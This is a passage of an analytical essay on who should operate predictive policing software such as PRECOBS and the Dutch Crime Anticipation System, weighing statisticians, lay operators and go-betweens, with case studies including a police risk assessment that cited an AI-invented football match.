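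The study only partly supports the case for statisticians, though. Data literacy requires much less skill than statistical expertise, and a department could achieve it without hiring anyone who can design a trial. Weston and colleagues also found that analysts and their managers had to handle relationships within the police to do their jobs well, which a statistics degree doesn't teach. Analysts built their skills mostly through their own motivation rather than through training their organisations arranged.

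### What the daily operator can leave to a central team

The comparisons and corrections described above are needed only occasionally, not daily. A department might compare its forecasts with a simple map of past crimes once or twice a year, using whatever measure of accuracy it prefers. It would simulate feedback before buying a system and again after a major change in the data. It would need someone to design a fair test when it introduces a new kind of patrol. A small central team could do all of this for many operators.

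Piza and Feng suggest something similar: a department could dedicate a few of its analysts to evaluation, so that the others needn't become experts. Even that is unrealistic for many departments, because about 41 per cent of the respondents were the only analyst in their agency. Those agencies would have to share a team with their neighbours, use a state office or find a university partner. North Rhine-Westphalia, which produced its SKALA forecasts centrally, already has the right structure for central evaluation.

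Another reason to keep evaluation separate is that it puts some distance between the evaluator and the chief who ordered the patrols. Piza and Feng note that police analysts may be more nervous than outsiders about reporting bad results to police leaders. They add that outside researchers can also be attached to a programme, especially one they invented.

The daily operator still needs enough data literacy to know when to call the team. They should know which offences the software counts and who usually reports them. They should expect a very bad month to be followed by a better one, and be suspicious of a drug forecast that keeps selecting streets that police already patrol. They also have to record every alert and every override, with the reason, so that the central team can evaluate those decisions. None of this requires the operator to fit a model. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as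 Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) similarly argues that analysts in intelligence agencies need basic training in AI but not the specialised statistical training required to build or operate the tools. The comparison is imperfect because police operators do run their software, but running PRECOBS takes a few clicks.

A central team also needs domain knowledge. The difference between burglary and drug data comes from who calls the police, which a column of offence counts doesn't show. A statistician who received both offences in one spreadsheet could fit an excellent model and miss the feedback. Somebody also has to turn the reports into usable data. In *Adding Government to Proof*, Leese (2025) followed crime analysts in a police department as they did this largely by hand, from reports he calls "ill-structured". This favours social scientists who have studied police records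 over statisticians who haven't.

### Why statistics can't identify a domestic dispute

Statistical training is least useful for the kind of alert that the operators in *Criminal Futures* liked to talk about. In one, the "burglary" was someone going back for a television after a break-up. If its record has the same time, method of entry, type of housing and stolen property as an ordinary burglary on the next street, any model that uses only those entries must give both the same risk.

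A statistician could check a sample of old cases and find that, say, one in ten burglaries of this type came from a domestic dispute. The department would then know roughly how many bad alerts to expect. But the estimate for each new case would still be one in ten, and more data of the same kind would only make that figure more precise. To find out which cases are disputes, someone has to read the officer's free-text description or ask the detective who spoke to the couple. A statistician could write a program to search the descriptions for mentions of a break-up, but it would miss any that nobody wrote down.

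It is also uncertain whether mistakes about single cases are the less serious kind. Operators in the German and Swiss study rejected many of their alerts. If most of those rejections were right, sending out every alert would have wasted a large share of the patrols, and the operators' domain knowledge saved more than a few hours. If most were wrong, the operators were discarding useful warnings. A statistician could help a department find out which by tracking what happened after a sample of rejected alerts, but would still need someone else to explain why the operators had rejected them.

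## The case for a lay operator with good software

Running PRECOBS takes neither police experience nor a statistics degree. A department could give the job to a lay operator, such as a clerk who can use a spreadsheet and read a burglary report, and leave the specialist knowledge to the people who build the software.

The best argument for a lay operator with good software is consistency. An analyst who reads forty burglary reports in a morning may miss a drilled window in the last one, or treat it differently from a drilled window in the first. PRECOBS applies the same rule to both. In *Criminal Futures*, a software developer says that the program can work out an area's near-repeat rate in a couple of seconds and, "if properly configured", produces no errors. A fixed rule is also easier to test than an analyst's judgment, because a department can run it on last year's burglaries and count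 how many alerts came before another burglary.

The condition "if properly configured" matters a great deal, because a program with a bad rule makes the same mistake on every report. Supporters of a lay operator can accept this, since they only have to claim that experts can do their work while designing and configuring the software, instead of every morning at every police station.

Specialists also don't always have better judgement to offer. One analyst told Egbert and Leese about a time when twenty alerts were active at once and the patrols couldn't cover them all. The analyst had no criteria for ranking them and chose "at random", which a lay operator could also have done.

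The argument can go too far, though. If the operator contributes nothing, the department would save even more by having no operator.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers have a scale for describing how much of a decision a person hands over to a computer. It comes from a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In the form in which people now usually cite it, the ten levels are:

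1. The computer gives no help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if a human approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless a human vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts and then informs a human.
8. The computer acts and informs a human only if asked.
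9. The computer acts and informs a human only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer acts without any human involvement.

Software that lists areas for an analyst is at level 2 if it shows every area with a risk score and at level 3 if it picks out a few. SKALA was at level 3 in its pilot because it marked a small share of the quarters and local officers chose among them.

Software that waits for approval is at level 5. The departments in *Criminal Futures* used their software in roughly this way, although a PRECOBS operator also had to write and email the memo.

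Software that sends areas straight to patrols is at level 7 if it also notifies an analyst, and higher if it doesn't. A developer interviewed for Kaufmann's *Who connects the dots?* (2019), a study of seven prediction programs, raised this possibility, worrying that a police agency might download the software and flood every hot spot with patrols, which in practice would mean "policing the poor minority communities". The program's makers hadn't wanted police to take its output so literally.

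The scale describes one decision at a time. A program might operate at level 7 when choosing the areas, while a sergeant still decides whether there is a car to send.

A lay operator is most plausible at level 5, where the operator only has to answer yes or no. At level 3 the operator has to choose between areas and needs some grounds for the choice. But someone who favours a lay operator has to explain why the department shouldn't go on to level 7. One good reason is that any careful reader can spot some errors, such as an alert for a burglary that the victim reported five days late. Another is accountability, since police have to be able to justify their patrols. Egbert and Leese cite the automation researchers Parasuraman and Wickens, who argue that in high-risk settings the operator should have a say in the decision. Both reasons assume that the operator actually reads the alerts. If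 the operator has automation bias and approves whatever appears on the screen, the department pays for an operator but gets the same decisions as at level 7.

### What a novice can learn from the PRECOBS colours

The PRECOBS interface makes alerts somewhat easier for a lay operator to read. It shows the burglary as a dot on a map and marks missing values in yellow, triggers in blue and anti-triggers in magenta.

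Suppose an alert shows a drilled window and stolen jewellery in blue, and the time of the burglary in yellow. A novice can see which details produced the alert and what is missing, and can phone the station to ask whether anyone has narrowed down the time. After a few dozen alerts, the novice will probably know most of the program's criteria by heart. If a smashed pane appears in magenta, the novice will know that it suggests an amateur. Magenta marks an anti-trigger, which is supposed to prevent an alert, so seeing it on a live alert is an obvious reason to ask a colleague.

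The novice can't tell from the colours whether an entry is correct. If an officer entered "levering" out of habit, the field isn't yellow, because it isn't empty. The colours also don't show how good the criteria are. Blue means that the makers of PRECOBS treat a drilled window as the sign of a professional, but a drilled window may predict very little in this particular city.

The colours also come from the same criteria as the alert, so a novice who approves an alert because it shows plenty of blue and no magenta has only repeated the software's reasoning. To check that reasoning, the operator needs information from another source. One department's checklist for operators helps here, because a layperson can phone a detective and ask whether police have already arrested someone.

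Another department required every operator to discuss each alert with a colleague and explain their reasons before accepting or rejecting it. If the colleague is an experienced analyst, this rule gives a lay operator access to expertise without a specialist at every desk, but two novices might simply agree with each other. Egbert and Leese observed and interviewed operators but didn't test them, so their study can't show how many bad alerts a novice with the colours, a checklist and a colleague would catch.

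### Choices that developers make before the operator starts

Kaufmann interviewed 11 people, including developers and police staff. One of them, when asked whether humans would drop out of making predictions, replied, "Well, someone needs to push that 'On' button". By the time an operator pushes it, other people have already made most of the analytical choices.

The developers first decide what to forecast. One said that the team settles this with its clients before looking at any data. Then they choose the data. Some developers wanted as much as possible, and one thought even sales of headache medicine might be relevant, though he added that privacy was probably a good reason not to record them. Others used only the type, place and time of each crime, partly because more data made the software harder to manage.

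Next, someone has to clean the data. Developers remove what they consider errors and sort unclear cases into categories, often by hand. They also decide which variables to remove, what counts as a crime pattern and when a match is good enough to report. In one system, the programmers then gave the software past data but withheld the crimes they wanted it to predict. The software tried millions of combinations of settings and kept those that came closest. (PRECOBS, with its fixed rules, doesn't learn in this way.)

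These choices can differ a great deal between programs. In *Predictive Policing and the Politics of Patterns*, Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese (2019) distinguish four styles of identifying patterns and find no single logic behind them. An operator who has learned what an alert means in one program shouldn't assume it means the same in another.

All this partly supports the case for a lay operator, who doesn't have to make these choices. But choices that suited the developers' data may not suit the local police. One officer told Kaufmann that about 20 per cent of the police entered 80 per cent of the information in the database. If those officers mostly work in one part of town, the forecasts may reflect their habits more than crime. A novice who sees only the finished forecast can't notice this, but an experienced analyst might.

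The developers disagreed about how much the user needs to understand. One thought that users didn't need to know how the software reached a result as long as it was good. Another wanted officers to see the reasons for a result and decide whether they were relevant. The case for a lay operator is strongest if the first developer is right, but somebody still has to establish that the results are good. A central team of statisticians could do that, and the lay operator would rely on its tests.

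### What a small force would save

If a force had 400 burglaries a year, one in ten led to an alert, and each alert took 15 minutes to check, the operator's job would take ten hours a year. No force would hire a specialist for that, and many have little money for analysts. Axios' *What AI means for the future of policing* (2026) reports a survey in which about 75 per cent of officers said understaffing had delayed their backup in emergencies. A chief with too few officers will probably want another patrol officer before another analyst.

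However, the operator's time is only a small part of the staff time that alerts use. If each alert sends a car to the area for two hours a day over seven days, it uses 14 hours of patrol time. If an experienced operator correctly rejects even one more bad alert a year than a novice does, that saves more time than a year's checking takes. The saving is smaller if patrols visit the area only when they have nothing else to do.

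In some of the departments that Egbert and Leese studied, patrols were rarely free. One interviewee said that on busy days cars near the city centre went from a traffic accident to a burglary to a robbery, and that forecasts would have "absolutely no effect" without more staff. The software made the shortage worse by identifying more areas at risk than analysts had found by hand. Some operators responded by tightening the criteria so that PRECOBS produced fewer alerts. Only experienced analysts dared to do this, and one of them stressed that "I have to know what I'm doing". A department with lay operators would need to lock the settings and have the software rank the alerts, so that patrols could work down the list until they ran out of time.

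Small forces also have too few burglaries for the software to learn from, which a cheaper operator can't fix. Even some large cities gave up PRECOBS for this reason. A force with 400 burglaries a year may be able to afford the clerk but still not get a reliable forecast. It would probably do better to share a central service, as the local forces in North Rhine-Westphalia do with SKALA.

### Plain-language tools since 2025

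When Egbert and Leese did their fieldwork, a lay operator worked with three colours and perhaps a checklist. Since then, police have begun using language models, which answer questions and write text in response to ordinary sentences. Guidance from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, *Generative AI in Policing* (2026), lists crime analysis among the uses of these models.

*Landscape Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Criminal Justice System* (Smith, Shute and colleagues, 2025), funded by the US National Institute of Justice, describes products already on sale in June 2025. Some search police reports, dispatch records and digital evidence together, then summarise the results, look for patterns and draft a report. The study lists planning patrol routes only as a possible future use.

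More police agencies have tried such tools since. South Fulton, a city near Atlanta, worked with IBM on a platform meant to save staff time and help predict crime patterns, according to Axios. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* reports that 35 agencies are in the early stages of adopting Longeye, an AI tool for investigations. SoundThinking, which took over the clients of the company behind PredPol, sells a chatbot for searching police records. The company claims in *Advancing Crime Investigation Tools with CrimeTracer's New Chatbot* that officers can type or speak everyday questions and get accurate results from more than a billion records.

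Tools like these could greatly strengthen the case for a lay operator. A language model can read the free-text description of every burglary and flag any mention of a break-up, an empty flat or a basement. It can also estimate how much of last month's fall in burglary was regression to the mean. A novice might not think to ask for either check, but the department could instruct the tool to run both on every alert. The novice would then start with a list of specific doubts to follow up.

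As of June 2025, there was little to show whether this works in practice. Smith and colleagues found "little empirical evidence" for or against the benefits that sellers of such products promised. The early research they cite was on tools that draft officers' incident reports, and it found no significant effect on the time officers spent writing. It did not test whether a language model helps a novice to judge forecasts. Researchers could test this by giving the same old alerts to novices and experienced analysts, with and without the tool, and comparing their decisions with what detectives later established. Britain may produce such tests. *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) announced a national centre with £75 million over three years to develop, test and roll out AI tools across all forces in England and Wales.

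Language models may also change the data that forecasting software uses. Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* lists recording and classifying crime among the tasks that the British government wants AI to take over. This could end officers' habit of choosing the first item in a menu. But if a tool fills in a method of entry that nobody observed, PRECOBS won't mark the field in yellow, as it does when the field is empty. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that officers inspect and sign the reports these tools draft, so the forecast operator would be relying on how carefully officers inspected them.

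### A football match that never took place

A case from Birmingham shows what can go wrong when police use a general AI tool for an analytical report. In October 2025, West Midlands Police wrote a risk assessment of a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, while a local safety group was reconsidering its advice to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets. The assessment cited a match against West Ham in November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in Britain, but that match never took place.

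Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the assessment in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*. The chief constable denied that the force had used AI, but another interviewee told the inspectors that the match came from a Microsoft Copilot search. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination*, the chief constable later admitted the error and apologised, and the force paused its use of Copilot.

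Some of the material in the assessment had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. Cooke concluded that the force had therefore failed to validate the material properly. Nobody at the force looked up West Ham's fixtures, which would have exposed the invented match. Anyone could have done that check, so the failure is a weaker argument for specialists than it seems.

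The assessment also contained errors that could have occurred without a computer. It stated that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a match in Paris. Cooke thought that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment of Maccabi's supporters. An analyst with the same belief might also have let the errors through.

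A forecast is hard to check because no record shows which burglaries would have happened without the patrols. But a lay operator can check the facts behind it if the software links every statement to the report it came from. Many police agencies haven't planned for errors, though. The National Policing Institute's *AI is already in your department* reports that 61 per cent of agencies had a person or committee in charge of AI, but a smaller share had defined what happens when its output is wrong.

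### Losing the skill to check

The main objection to a lay operator is that people who stop doing an analysis lose the ability to check it. Egbert and Leese cite several studies of automation to support this. In one, a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people worked on a navigation task with advice from a computer, which then failed. Those who had lost track of the situation under automation took longer to decide what to do. The experiment shows that people can lose track of a task while a computer does it, not that they lose a skill over several years. It also didn't involve police analysts, and *Criminal Futures* doesn't measure whether their skills declined after PRECOBS arrived.

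A department that relies on lay operators can lose its analytical skill, even though the operators themselves have none to lose. Most PRECOBS operators came from existing police staff, and some had probably learned to recognise an odd alert by doing crime analysis themselves. Their successors may only ever have approved and rejected alerts. This matters most when a department stops using the software, as happened in Baden-Württemberg and Basel-Land. Somebody then has to find the patterns by hand again, which a clerk who has spent five years processing alerts won't know how to do.

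How serious the loss is depends on the software. Counting burglaries in the squares of a map is simple enough for a new analyst to learn. With a system like SKALA, which uses hundreds of factors, no analyst ever did the full calculation by hand, so automation can't have taken that skill away. The problem with such a system is that the operator may never have been able to follow the calculation.

Supporters of a lay operator can reply that a department can teach checking as a separate skill. A trainer could take fifty old burglary reports and plant errors in ten of them, for example by changing a date or recording a basement as a living room. The trainees would look for the errors and find out straight away which ones they had missed. Ordinary work gives much worse feedback, because a quiet week after a rejected alert proves very little. Egbert and Leese don't describe a department that trained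 its operators this way, so the method's value is untested.

Such exercises teach people to catch the errors that the trainer has thought of. Analysts who work through raw reports also find unexpected errors, which is how some noticed that officers were picking the first item in the menu. A department could have its lay operators periodically analyse a month of burglaries by hand and compare the result with the software's alerts, but after a year or two of this they would hardly be laypeople.

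## The case for a go-between, and the problem of a true account

A department can divide the work so that nobody has to be an expert in both burglary and statistics. Data scientists build the model, police managers decide where to send patrols, and a go-between explains each side's work to the other.

The go-between has to explain things to both managers and data scientists. Suppose a model forecasts burglaries on a few streets on Thursday afternoon. The manager wants to know what to do, so the go-between reads the reports of recent burglaries there and suggests patrolling the alley behind the houses, where the burglar got in. If the model also forecasts car break-ins in a pedestrian zone, the go-between takes this to the data scientists, who look for a mistake in the data.

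The two sides do seem to need help, at least in the Netherlands. For *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (2023), Fest, Schäfer and colleagues interviewed 21 people who worked with data and algorithms for the Dutch national police. The interviewees often had degrees in fields like data science or mathematics, but little experience of everyday police work. Most were also new to the job, with less than two years in it on average. Managers and users often couldn't say what they wanted. One interviewee described inventing several interpretations of a request and taking them back to the people who made it. They usually agreed, "because they don't have a better idea themselves".

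The weakness of using a go-between is that the manager sees an account of the forecast instead of the forecast itself. The manager doesn't know the model well enough to notice if the account is wrong, and the data scientists may never hear it.

### What each reader needs from an account

PRECOBS operators already do some of a go-between's work when they turn an alert into a memo. *Criminal Futures* reports that the memo's readers, from planners to patrol officers, have different questions.

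The planning unit has to weigh the alert against traffic accidents, major events and other crimes. It needs to know which hours to cover and whether to send officers in uniform or plain clothes. In memos, one analyst reminded planners that a dusk alert required nothing on Sundays, because people are at home that evening and the area gets no burglaries. This advice saves a shift and gives planners a reason they can question. One of the two memos that Egbert and Leese reproduce has no such advice and leaves the choice of measures to its readers.

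Patrol officers mostly need the map. A police interviewee wanted the officers' handout to have "no frills", and the officers generally liked it that way. One said he would use it to plan a route, entering the area from one street and working across it, with the railway tracks as the edge. Younger officers who didn't yet know the city found the map particularly useful. None of them needed the theory of near repeats, though it would help them to know that a burglar had come in through the back.

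An account also has to reach its readers. Officers overlooked alerts among their other emails and rarely looked for them on the police intranet. One analyst described himself as the "guilty conscience" who rang colleagues about new alerts. Supervisors had more success when they handed out the map at the briefing before a shift.

The operator's doubts tend not to reach the patrol, since the patrol's map doesn't show how confident the operator was. Egbert and Leese write that the map turns a possibility into a "quasi fact". A patrol officer can probably do without a percentage, but a supervisor with one free car and two alerts needs some idea of which alert is stronger to choose sensibly. Even the words "weak" and "strong" would help.

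The public needs less than any of these readers. Most of the departments had considered telling residents that they lived in a risk area, but almost all decided against it, largely because they feared alarming people. The cantonal police of Aargau did post a general warning on Facebook about burglars in the small town of Muri.

A good account can be short and can differ from one reader to the next. The hard part is leaving things out without changing what the forecast means.

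### How the Crime Anticipation System worked

The most detailed study of a police go-between concerns the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which the Dutch police built in-house and used nationwide. Lauren Waardenburg, working with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva, studied its use at a station in a large Dutch city for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. She observed the station's intelligence officers for 565 hours and conducted 33 formal interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, managers and patrol officers. She also did some of the work herself and showed new staff how to use the software. Waardenburg (2021) reports the study in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, and it also appeared as a journal article, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

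CAS divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square the data scientists assembled three years of data in two-week steps, covering 47 predictors. Nineteen described the population, such as the average house price and the number of one-parent households. The other 28 described past crime, such as the number of burglaries in the last two weeks and the time since the last one. The data scientists left out data on individuals, partly to prevent profiling.

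The model was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted predictors and converts the total into a probability. Every week the software refitted the model, calculated the probability of each type of crime in each square and coloured the squares above a threshold, using darker colours for higher probabilities. Users could also see in which four-hour blocks crime was most likely.

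The developers doubted that police officers would study these maps. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (2018), an earlier report on the same research by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, quotes the lead developer, whom they call Dennis. Dennis, who had previously worked in marketing, thought the police selected people who were more eager to act than to think. He wanted someone to explain the forecasts by "echoing what the police officers themselves say".

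The job went to the intelligence officers. Until then they had mostly searched databases for colleagues, a low-status task that required no particular knowledge of technology or police work. Evaluators from the Dutch police academy, who had watched a trial of CAS, recommended that the intelligence officers update each forecast (for example, after an arrest), add details such as the usual method of entry, and explain why the software had made it. The data scientists agreed, but didn't think the intelligence officers had to understand the model, and one said that "they just get the maps".

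### From messenger to curator

Waardenburg divides what happened next into three roles for the intelligence officers, who began as "messengers". CAS covered four types of crime and 42 four-hour blocks a week, so an officer had to make 168 selections from a drop-down menu to see all the forecasts. The officer then typed each forecast into a Word document, which listed about 28 time slots and 56 locations a week. The officers didn't know what the managers needed or what the forecasts were based on, and they left nothing out because they were afraid of dropping one that turned out to be right.

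The managers hardly used the lists. One said they were quick to ignore forecasts that were too broad. The data scientists weren't satisfied either, and wanted the intelligence officers to add who might commit the burglary and why it might happen there.

The officers then became "interpreters" and tried to learn about the model and police work. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why CAS had marked a square. One said that even the top three reasons would be useful. Another, Fred, said he would suggest patrols if the forecast came from many past crimes. If it came from population data that indicated wealthy residents, he would suggest warning them and getting them to improve their locks.

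The data scientists sent a list of the predictors, but it didn't show which ones had mattered for a particular square. So the intelligence officers went through the police reports on their own. They noticed that when people came home from work to find a burglary, the report gave a period such as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. They concluded that CAS was counting only the start of the period. If they were right, some of the morning burglaries in the forecasts reflected when people left for work instead of when burglars came.

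A go-between should pass on this kind of discovery, and the officers did. They suggested another way to calculate the times, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". When an intelligence officer reported that CAS was forecasting car break-ins where cars weren't allowed, Dennis answered, perhaps correctly, that the place was a parking area. But the two groups worked in different buildings and met about twice a year, so they had little chance to settle such questions together.

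The intelligence officers had more success with the police. They printed out forecasts, sat down with patrol officers and asked about the locks, houses, parking and street lighting in the area. They learned that managers wanted very little text and something definite to do, so they cut the 28 time slots to five and the 56 locations to two. They annotated the remaining forecasts with likely causes, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, and sometimes with the name and photograph of a suspect.

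The managers were pleased and gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. But the officers had removed more than nine in ten of the locations before any manager saw them. One of their rules was to delete a burglary forecast if there had been no burglary the week before. That makes sense to someone who thinks mainly in terms of near repeats, but CAS also used three years of crime data and the make-up of the population. The rule therefore removed the forecasts that gave police information they couldn't get from last week's reports.

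Adding suspects is a bigger concern. The data scientists had kept individuals out of the data, and the intelligence officers put them back in by hand. Someone who has committed burglaries in the area before may be a reasonable lead, but CAS had estimated only where and when a burglary was likely. A photograph beside the forecast could therefore make the evidence against that person look stronger than it was.

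In the end the intelligence officers became "curators" and largely set CAS aside. They had their IT desk build a tool in Excel for storing police reports, labelling them and finding patterns. It calculated the usual times of past crimes from a weighted average of the periods in the reports. It made no forecasts, but the officers could follow how it reached its results and trusted it more than CAS.

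The Excel tool's results sometimes differed from those of CAS. In one comparison, CAS forecast home burglaries between noon and 4 p.m. on Monday and Thursday. The Excel tool showed no hours on Monday, one on Tuesday and two separate hours on Thursday, both outside the period CAS gave. For public nuisance, CAS marked the first hours of Saturday and Sunday, while the tool marked late evening on Thursday and Friday. These results partly agreed, because late Friday evening and early Saturday morning are part of the same night. Waardenburg didn't compare either set of results with the crimes that followed, so it is unclear which was more accurate.

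One intelligence officer said that they now saw the problem first and then checked whether CAS supported their judgement. This check is useful only if they would reconsider their judgement when CAS did not support it.

By this time the intelligence officers were giving managers a single slide with a short piece of advice and no source. The head of the intelligence department thought managers "just need a clear recommendation" and shouldn't have to hear which tools had produced it. Managers looked at their phones during the explanations and usually did what the slide recommended. They never noticed that the officers had replaced the forecasts. The data scientists believed the officers were making those forecasts meaningful to the police.

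### The 47 per cent fall in burglary

While the intelligence officers were still interpreting CAS forecasts, the station won a national award for the largest reduction in burglaries, which had fallen by 47 per cent in a year. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm.

The fall does not prove that CAS worked. The station stood out because its fall was the largest among the 168 Dutch police stations, so some of it was probably luck and regression to the mean. Burglary may also have been falling for reasons unrelated to the station, and Waardenburg mentions that criminals may have been turning to cybercrime. Nobody had set aside similar areas without the forecasts for comparison.

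Even if the police did cause the fall, it is hard to say which part of their work was responsible. The managers acted on a small selection of CAS's output, to which the intelligence officers had added advice and information about suspects and locks. The officers' reading of police reports could account for the whole fall, or the managers may simply have paid more attention to burglary that year. To separate these explanations, the station would have had to use the unedited forecasts in some randomly chosen weeks and the officers' selection in others, and keep a record of both.

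### Could anyone have explained a CAS forecast?

The intelligence officers gave up on CAS partly because they believed nobody could explain it. The data scientists had told them it was hard to see why the algorithm had made a forecast. They also claimed that finding patterns in so many variables took "such complex mathematical reasoning that it probably extends beyond human reasoning".

Waardenburg largely accepts that the model was opaque in practice, even to its makers, because it used so much data and made so many forecasts. But she also calls it a "relatively basic and simple" kind of learning algorithm, and a logistic regression is easier to interpret than the data scientists suggested.

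An invented example shows how. Suppose that an average square has a score of −5 for burglary. One particular square differs from the average in three ways:

- It has had several burglaries in the last two weeks, which adds 1.8.
- The last burglary was very recent, which adds 0.7.
- Its house prices are somewhat higher, which adds 0.2.

The total is −5 + 1.8 + 0.7 + 0.2 = −2.3. Logistic regression converts a score *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where e is about 2.718. A score of −2.3 gives a probability of about 9 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for the average square.

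Anyone can see that the recent burglaries contributed two-thirds of the rise in the score (1.8 of 2.7 points). With an average number of recent burglaries, the square would have had a score of −4.1 and a probability of 1.6 per cent. With average house prices instead, the probability would still have been 7.6 per cent.

CAS had 47 predictors instead of three, so the full list would be too long for a memo. But a program could sort the contributions and print the largest three, which is what one of the intelligence officers had asked for. It could also add up the contributions from past crime and from the population separately, which would answer Fred's question. In the example, past crime accounts for 2.5 of the 2.7 points, so Fred would recommend patrols.

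To produce this breakdown, the data scientists needed each predictor's weight and its value for the square. The software had to use both to calculate the probability, so a breakdown was possible in principle for the model that Waardenburg describes. It is less clear how much work it would have taken. The examples in her appendix show made-up predictors and probabilities but no weights, and the forecasts of the time of day may have come from a separate calculation that needed its own explanation.

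Dennis's better argument was that nobody could find the best rules by studying the data with common sense, because there were too many possible combinations. That is a good reason to let a computer choose the weights, but once it has, working out each factor's contribution takes only multiplication and addition. His argument would be stronger for a more complex model, such as a large neural network, whose calculations don't reduce to a simple sum.

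The breakdown shows what raised the estimate, which may not be what causes burglary. High house prices might raise the estimate only because the expensive streets are near a motorway exit. Some predictors also overlap. A square with many burglaries in the last two weeks will usually have had one very recently, so the model may split the contribution between those two predictors differently from week to week. It would be safer to report their combined contribution of 2.5 points as "recent burglaries".

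The intelligence officers had asked a good question but didn't know enough statistics to challenge the answer. Someone who had worked with logistic regression could have asked for the weights. A go-between therefore seems to need somewhat more than data literacy, but much less than building the model requires. The police knowledge was easier to acquire, since these officers had started with little of it and learned what managers wanted by asking them.

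### Accounts that are believed and accounts that are true

Managers may believe an account that doesn't describe the forecast. An account is true to the model if it gives the real reasons for the software's estimate, and true to the facts if what it says about the area and its crimes is correct. An account can be believed, true to the model or true to the facts without being either of the other two.

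The messengers' lists gave an accurate but partial account of the model, and managers ignored them. A memo that attributes a CAS forecast to outdated locks may be right that the locks are old, but it misdescribes the model if the model had no data on locks. A memo that attributes the forecast to two recent burglaries may describe the model accurately and still get the facts wrong, for instance if one incident recorded as a burglary was somebody fetching a television after a break-up.

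The curators' slides were the most widely believed of all. They may also have been accurate, but they no longer described CAS forecasts. Waardenburg and colleagues noticed that as the intelligence officers' own judgement became more important, police officers paradoxically became more convinced that algorithms made better and more objective decisions than people did.

Dennis's idea of echoing what police officers say helps explain how this can happen. Officers readily believe an account that fits their experience, and a go-between who has talked to them knows what will fit. But almost any square in a city has something nearby that could explain a burglary, such as student housing, poor lighting or a known offender. If CAS had marked a different square by mistake, the go-between could probably have found a convincing reason for that one too.

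Both kinds of truth are fairly easy to check. A data scientist can test whether house prices explain a forecast by replacing them with the average and running the calculation again. If the probability barely changes, house prices weren't the main reason. An officer can check whether the locks are old by looking at them. Finding out whether new locks would prevent the next burglary is harder, because it would take a trial.

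For a single patrol, a busy manager can reasonably care only whether the advice is good. Over time, though, a manager who credits the software with the intelligence officers' work may keep the software and cut the officers. The reasons for a forecast can also affect what the police should do, as Fred pointed out. And if a resident asks why her street has so many patrols, "the algorithm marked it" would be a false answer.

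The intelligence officers may have been right to prefer their own analysis. They read the reports, used more sources than CAS did, and had found what looked like a flaw in its forecasts of times. But they were wrong to hide the change. They could have disclosed it in a line at the bottom of the slide, such as "Based on our own reading of last month's reports; CAS does not mark this area", which would have been short enough even for managers who wanted as little detail as possible.

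Other Dutch police seem to have been more open about combining sources. Website voor de politie's *3 misverstanden over predictive policing* (three misunderstandings about predictive policing) describes a case from the centre of Utrecht in spring 2018. Most serious crime was falling, but both the ordinary crime figures and CAS showed a continuing problem with car break-ins, especially in car parks. According to the story's heading, police were looking for a small grey vehicle. CAS could help show where the problem was, but a description of a vehicle had to come from another source. The site stresses that the police team, not the system, decides what officers do.

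### When satisfied users are the main test

If managers believe a false account, the data scientists may learn the wrong lesson from it. Fest and colleagues asked their interviewees how they decided that a system was good enough for a trial or regular use. Of those who discussed this, about 83 per cent considered user satisfaction the most important factor. The interviewees also tested accuracy, but most admitted that there was usually no agreed standard for passing. One described a dashboard that had to turn green before a system could go into use, but said that data scientists "just kinda make up" such standards.

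User satisfaction would have been a very misleading test of CAS at the station Waardenburg studied. The managers there were happy with the advice and followed it, though much of it came from a spreadsheet. A survey of them would have measured how well the intelligence officers presented their advice, and the data scientists would have learned almost nothing from it about the model.

The data professionals also tended to assume that somebody else would catch their mistakes. About 85 per cent felt less responsible because so many other people were involved, including managers, code reviewers and the staff who made the final decisions. A human did have the last word at Waardenburg's station, but the managers relied on the intelligence officers to judge the forecasts. The intelligence officers had stopped reporting faults that the data scientists didn't seem to want to hear about, so CAS could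 have become much worse without anyone telling its makers.

The interviews covered many kinds of systems, from tools for detectives to programs that transcribe speech, and took place after Waardenburg had finished her fieldwork. They don't show how the makers of CAS judged their own work. But other evidence suggests that the checks on CAS were incomplete. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) included CAS among the six and found that the police did not check it for bias. The police phased the system out from 1 December 2025 after one of their regular evaluations, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's list of the algorithms it uses.

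### Making the arrangement work

Waardenburg recommends clear limits on what a go-between may change, and close monitoring. She also wants developers and police staff to work together from the start and learn something about each other's field. At the station she studied, this would have required the go-betweens and data scientists to meet far more often than twice a year, and the data scientists to treat a complaint about burglary times as a possible error in the software.

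Monitoring takes little work if the go-between keeps the original forecasts and records each change and the reason for it, as an operator should for an override. After a year, a statistician can use these records to check whether the 54 locations that the intelligence officers removed each week had fewer burglaries than the two they kept, and whether the locations they added did any better.

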